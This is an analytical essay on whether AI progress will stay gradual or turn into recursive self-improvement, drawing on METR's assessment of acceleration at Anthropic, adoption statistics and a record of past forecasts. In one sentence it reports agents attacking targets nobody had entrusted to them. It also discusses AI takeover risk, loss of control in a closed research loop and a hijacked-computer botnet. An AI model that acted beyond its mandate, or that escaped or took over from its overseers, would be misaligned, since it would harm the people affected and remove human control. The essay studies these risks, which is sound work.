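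They are confident about control partly because they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interest, so the prediction may still hold as worded, but the result makes it much harder to dismiss superhuman persuasion as an unfounded worry.

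Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything consequential, and most of them probably will. But the agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident attacked targets that nobody had entrusted to them, so careful adoption by customers would not have prevented it.

### Three senses of "normal"

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, which they mean as a description of current systems, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat AI. Electricity and the internet are also normal technologies in this sense, so a normal technology can have large effects. A reader can accept the description and still reject the prediction, because people might control today's AI but lose control of a later system.

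Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to clear up misunderstandings that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They hadn't meant that AI's effects would be mundane or predictable, and they conceded that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also hadn't predicted that models would stop improving. Some readers had come round to their view after finding GPT-5 disappointing. They thought this was a mistake, because their argument doesn't depend on how good the latest model is.

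*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that machines will be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. The complaint about the label is fair, but it does not weaken the argument that society will adopt AI slowly.

A more important change concerns self-improvement. The original essay says that the argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". In a footnote to the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) then announced a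 research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But because the framework holds only until a discontinuity, it can't be used to show that one won't happen.

### Electricity in the factory

The main precedent for this objection is the electrification of American factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share didn't pass half until about 1920.

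A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners at first replaced only the engine with an electric one, which saved little. The large gains came after they realised that electricity could carry power wherever they wanted it. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which also required new training and different ways of hiring and managing people.

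Software engineering looks similar so far. In his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job before AI. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, a tool that did the coding instantly would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. A company that wants a larger speedup has to reorganise the other two thirds, and Narayanan thinks this reorganisation has not really started.

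The comparison with electricity is poor in other respects. Electricity needed power stations and wires, while AI reaches customers through computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this removes one delay. They think it also makes adoption feel faster than it is, because people now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear about it.

AI models also change far more quickly than motors did. A better model might fit into existing work with less rearrangement, but a company may hesitate to reorganise itself around a product that will be out of date in six months. AI could also help to redesign the workplace, which electric motors could not do for the factory. *AI is Not Normal Technology* presents this difference as the main flaw in the analogy. It argues that electricity may be the wrong comparison because earlier technologies assisted human thought,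 whereas AI imitates it.

### Why the laboratory loop is untouched

The objection denies that the world will change suddenly, but it is compatible with sudden progress in the models. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates these two questions and observes that people often conflate them. The objection counts against only the last of the three predictions Williams lists, that the world will be radically transformed soon after superintelligence arrives.

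An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready. The company's staff know the technology, its code is easy to test, and it needs no approval from a medical regulator. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic reports that giving AI more of the development work is speeding up its progress. In a passage Smith quotes, METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration. So adoption seems to have had a large effect in at least one workplace within a couple of years.

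Narayanan cautioned in September 2026 that delegating tasks is several steps short of an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. In Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its work, the highest level of automation was still at 0%. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep doing whatever is too hard to specify as a task.

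Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means more progress. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. A million automated researchers might therefore publish a great many papers without opening many new lines of research.

These doubts about the loop are reasonable, but they concern judgment and ideas inside the laboratory, and would be just as strong if every hospital adopted new software overnight. Narayanan himself treats a fully closed loop as a special case. He thinks it is where people could lose control of AI, and that regulating it would be more useful than regulating how much compute a company uses.

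### Adoption in 2026

Outside the laboratories, many people use AI but far fewer depend on it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

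The effects on profit and output are smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. This increase comes from building and financing AI rather than from using it to work better. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

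Consumers took up AI much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and more than a billion people now use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the early figures mostly reflect curiosity. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In an August 2024 survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), where he finds the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

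In reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that surveys of adults can miss work that companies have automated completely. It also argues that search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, are better comparisons for AI. Even so, the figures for 2026 fit a gradual process much better than a sudden one.

They are weaker evidence about why adoption is slow. Patel has argued for a year and a half that today's models are less useful at work because they lack basic learning abilities. If he is right, companies are turning down a technology that isn't ready, and a model that could learn a job as a new employee does might spread quickly.

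Narayanan's own research gives this explanation some support. He and his colleagues found that over about two years, the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if it succeeds at the same 70% every time, but much less useful if any task might fail. Better engineering could fix this unreliability without any change in society.

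McKinsey's figure suggests the opposite, because it stayed flat while models improved enormously. But it counts companies that see any effect at all, so it would not show whether the effect had grown at companies that already had one.

### How AI could matter before it spreads

**AI could help firms adopt it.** In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't learn any human task, including managing other AIs. Companies could pay people to record themselves at work and train models on the recordings. An AI trained this way could study a firm, rewrite its software and teach its staff. Entrepreneurs could also start companies designed around AI, and these could take customers from older firms that never adapted.

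This would shorten delays caused by a lack of skilled labour, but would do less about delays caused by biology or law. Testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, partly because researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although better equipment has long existed.

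**A few users may be enough for AI to have large effects.** Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 forecast, describes a scenario in which hundreds of millions of automated researchers do a decade's worth of work on algorithms in a year or less, giving whoever controls the result enormous power. This scenario doesn't depend on ordinary businesses adopting AI. Nuclear weapons changed international politics when only one or two countries had them, but Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of AI accidents to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, and leave military AI out of their analysis.

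Slow adoption would not delay the botnet that Amodei fears either, since the computers it would hijack are already online. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the defences around AI, and they point out that AI also helps defenders find the flaws in their own systems. That is good advice, but by their own account hospitals and governments adopt new tools slowly. This applies to defensive tools too, and an attacker needs to find only one organisation that has not yet adopted them.

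**Gradual progress can still go very far.** In his introduction to Naam's sceptical essay, Smith doubted that the dispute over an intelligence explosion matters much in practice. AI is already superhuman in many respects, and he expects ordinary progress to soon make it strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He wrote that, with or without an explosion, "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike."

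If AI took as long as electricity did to show up in productivity, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the gains would arrive in about 2062. If Smith's forecast were also right, society would have to cope with vastly superhuman machines about two decades before it had finished adapting to the present ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to describe a world that far ahead, because they think doing so would be as futile as predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

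## What measurements and past predictions show

Outsiders rarely get to measure how fast AI is improving inside a laboratory, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic let in METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development, although before publication Anthropic removed most of what METR found persuasive.

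### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The team took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models.

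The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. METR warns that the link between these tasks and broader real-world ability is uncertain, and that models already score near the top on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

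METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI can't yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the 80% on trust, although they can examine the graph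 behind the 1.9.

METR's independence is also open to question. Partway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Karpf had warned that people who evaluate Anthropic from the inside would eventually apply for jobs there, and one member of METR's team discussed a role, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed both facts and had a colleague review that person's work. It also criticised Anthropic's public account of the acceleration, which an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would have been unlikely to do.

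### Other explanations for the steeper line

When METR included models from every developer, the recent rate fell to 1.4 times the earlier one. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poorer guide to real progress. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

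Progress might also have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. Early in 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from released models alone for a single jump at that point. But the unreleased models continue along the steeper line, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph on the forum LessWrong and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. In that case progress did accelerate, but by less than METR's headline figure.

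New techniques can make AI capabilities improve faster without any help from AI. Epoch AI had earlier found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, including its own index and METR's time horizon. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Human researchers developed that method, and they could develop another that speeds up progress again.

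Time horizon measurements for the newest models are too imprecise to settle the matter. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein on the figure for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures published by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 using Epoch AI's index gives a task horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

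These are the best data yet on how much harder ordinary work is than a benchmark, but they don't contradict METR directly. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published any as detailed as OpenAI's. Some real requests are also vague or impossible, so a horizon based on them will be short even for an excellent worker. The horizon's slow growth is the more serious problem for anyone expecting an intelligence explosion. If it continues, AI may be improving much faster at tasks with clear answers than at the work laboratories need done.

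### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more.

1. **From overall progress to better methods.** A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Since training compute didn't start growing faster, better methods must account for all of the extra speed. Suppose compute and methods used to supply two doublings a year each, or four altogether. A doubled pace means eight. Compute still supplies two, so methods must supply six, three times as many as before. Had methods supplied twice as many doublings as compute to begin with, the answer would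 be 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. **From better methods to research labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, in the Cobb-Douglas form, so the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Research that goes two to three times as fast therefore needs labour to be four to nine times as productive.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to now.** Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace, so after several months Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold.

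She uses "tenfold" to mean that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. That is more useful than having ten times the staff, because ten people working on one problem duplicate and delay each other's work.

The result is very sensitive to the figure at the start. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, since AI isn't responsible for all of the acceleration. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to that figure and to the ends of METR's range, assuming that compute and methods used to contribute equally:

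| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in finding better methods | Speed-up in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (80% of the acceleration, if the total is 1.3) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.7 (Lifland and colleagues) | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 (Cotra's starting point) | 3 | 9 |
| 2.6 (80% of the acceleration, if the total is 3) | 4.2 | 18 |

Cotra calls her tenfold figure very uncertain, and the table supports this. Even before the third step, METR's range is compatible with researchers being anywhere from about twice as fast to 18 times as fast.

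The second step also assumes that the compute available for experiments has grown only as fast as before. METR's statement that compute wasn't the cause refers to training compute. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, AI labour contributed less than Cotra thinks.

The assumption of equal importance matters even more. If chips and labour were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the speed of research on the same chips, so a threefold speed-up would be impossible. If METR's estimate is right and experiments didn't get extra chips, either labour can replace compute more easily than this elasticity implies or AI has made each experiment more informative. This is some evidence against the tightest version of the compute bottleneck, though it comes from one company and one year.

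Cotra notes that her figure agrees well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their gain at about twelvefold. These reports are weak support for her figure. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but the experiment shows that such impressions can be badly wrong.

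### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was a fourfold gain, but Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat smaller.

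Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated in July how much eight times as much code would increase research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as thinking and writing, and that AI helped only with the code. If the two kinds of work have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas production function, research output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

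Kwa's estimate of the overall gain stays close to 2.8 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for researchers' other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time from coding to thinking. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times as fast, which would have freed a great deal of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, researchers will be coding nearly all day, and because their coding hours have doubled, a much smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold increase.

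The argument is weakest in assuming that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs than people do. If it needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research about 2.1-fold. People also write programs they wouldn't have written before, some of them nearly useless, and some people may code more because it has become more fun. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5-fold. Not everyone at METR agreed, and one colleague thought that wordy and low-value code together could invalidate the argument.

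Kwa's estimate is a test of Cotra's. Cotra's first two steps, run backwards, imply that researchers who are 2.5 times as productive find better methods about 1.6 times as fast. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress is then only about 1.3 times as fast as before, at the bottom of the range METR considers likely. AI's help could have grown severalfold between the spring and November, and Kwa left out help with work other than coding. If these don't explain the difference, either Kwa's figure is too low or METR's is too high.

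Other internal measures suggest that the help has been growing quickly. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task is ideal for AI because it has a fixed goal and success can be measured by timing the program. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding work, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May.

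Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes that laboratories track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. On the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026). Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first, but people may be keeping the hardest ones for themselves.

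### Why a doubling isn't yet a runaway

A single year of faster progress is consistent with both a one-time boost from AI and an acceleration that sustains itself. Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 15 points a year on the capability index and now gain 30. If AI has given research a one-time boost, the models will keep gaining 30 points a year, or 150 points in five years instead of 75. If the acceleration sustains itself, the next 30 points might take six months, and the 30 after that only three months.

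Anthropic has also been adding staff and chips, but a self-sustaining acceleration could continue without these additions. Cotra's third step implies that even a steady doubled pace would require AI's contribution to keep growing. If the models stopped becoming more useful to researchers, progress would gradually slow as improvements became harder to find.

METR's assessment does not directly measure how much each extra index point helps research. In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that self-sustaining acceleration would require a gain of 15% per point, and that the actual gain was roughly 9%. The new evidence allows a rough estimate of the actual gain, using dprkay's reading of the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year. If AI had given Anthropic's researchers no help in October 2025 and had made them ten times as productive a year later, the gain per point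 would be about 8%. If their self-reported productivity gain went from fourfold in March to twelvefold in November, the gain per point would be about 6%.

Even these generous assumptions leave the average well below 15%, so a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. The comparison is imprecise, because Anthropic's index may not use exactly the same units as Epoch AI's, and researchers who think ten times as fast are worth more than ten times as many researchers. Lifland and colleagues also think that each recent point must have added more than the one before. If so, the loop could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests, or past it.

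Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most worrying part of the assessment, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks.

### How forecasters responded

Lifland and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote *AI 2027*, changed their forecasts within days. They calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts the world five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep its automated researchers than employ the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

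Their reasoning doesn't depend entirely on a runaway feedback loop. One of their simplest methods assumes progress continues at its recent rate, and still gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another uses staff reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028.

In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. A speed-up that large then seemed to happen, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly revised the model, though they admit they couldn't reach strong conclusions about what was wrong with it. They would have had reason to revise it less, because METR itself wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times.

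Patel also shortened his timeline considerably. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a real possibility. He points out that when growth is exponential, small errors in estimating the acceleration cause large errors in the predicted date.

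### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk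 of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In early November Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met it. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra interprets the evidence to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in practice.

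Both positions are defensible because the policy doesn't say how much of the doubling AI must cause. If the total speedup is 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has not doubled the pace. But if AI only has to be the main cause of a rate close to two, the company had probably met the threshold by October. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, so a rule that depends on it leaves a company a lot of freedom to choose when to announce the result.

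### What 25 researchers expected

Field and colleagues published interviews in March 2026 that show what people in the field thought a year before these measurements. Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at leading AI companies, and four more used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven of the interviewees through their papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through contacts and recommendations.

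Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The questions covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what risks and rules would follow. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people.

Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed mainly about how clear the path was. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would easily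 produce ideas but have trouble telling good ones from bad.

Interviewees at the companies explained the divide by saying that they had seen earlier objections fail one after another, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improvement. One academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so working there may not be what convinced them.

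The study describes the divide only approximately, because a single author grouped the answers into themes and the researchers used Claude to sort the interviewees into the categories shown in their charts.

Some interviewees named signs that would change their minds or confirm their expectations. One suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which Cotra now thinks has happened at Anthropic. Another guessed that AI might manage 40-hour tasks after five more doublings of the time horizon. Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their most useful research models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. METR's estimate rose once it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, so what outsiders learn from public benchmarks may already be several months out of date.

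### How earlier predictions fared

The best-known early predictions of superhuman machines were decades too early. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on when he expected computers to match the processing power of the brain. According to the wiki article *Katja Grace*, in 2008 computers reached the power he had projected for 2010, but human-level AI didn't arrive with it. Forecasts that extend a trend on a capability index can fail in the same way, by predicting the index correctly but being wrong about what will follow from it.

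Since about 2020, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI progress, at least on benchmarks and the speed of research. In a 2020 report, Cotra gave a 10% chance of AI that transforms the world by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In an argument about Anthropic six years later, she warned that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year". Ryan Greenblatt, who helped her with the modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

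The predictions in the table aren't a fair sample, because people remember bold claims better than dull ones. Several of the most alarming predictions can't yet be judged right or wrong.

| Prediction | Outlook | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965: Good thinks an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000 | Utopian | Wrong about the date |
| 1988: Moravec expects human-level AI by 2010 | Utopian | Wrong, though he was nearly right about computing power |
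| 1993: Vinge expects the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Dystopian | Too early; AI now beats the best people at some tasks but not at nearly all |
| 2022: Forecasters with excellent records give AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Sceptical | AI reached that score in July 2025 |
| April 2025: *AI 2027* describes automated research leading to superintelligence within a few years | Dystopian in one ending, mainly hopeful in the other | Five months ahead of schedule on research speed, by its authors' reckoning; far behind on real-world tasks, by Naam's |
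| December 2025: Dettmers gives scaling one or two more years before it becomes physically infeasible | Sceptical | Undecided; chips are still improving, and sites due in 2028 are under construction |
| August 2026: The most aggressive forecast by the *AI 2027* group gives less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November | A forecast from authors who warn of disaster | Apparently too cautious, if METR's estimate is right |
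| November 2026: Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years | Dystopian | Undecided until late 2029 |
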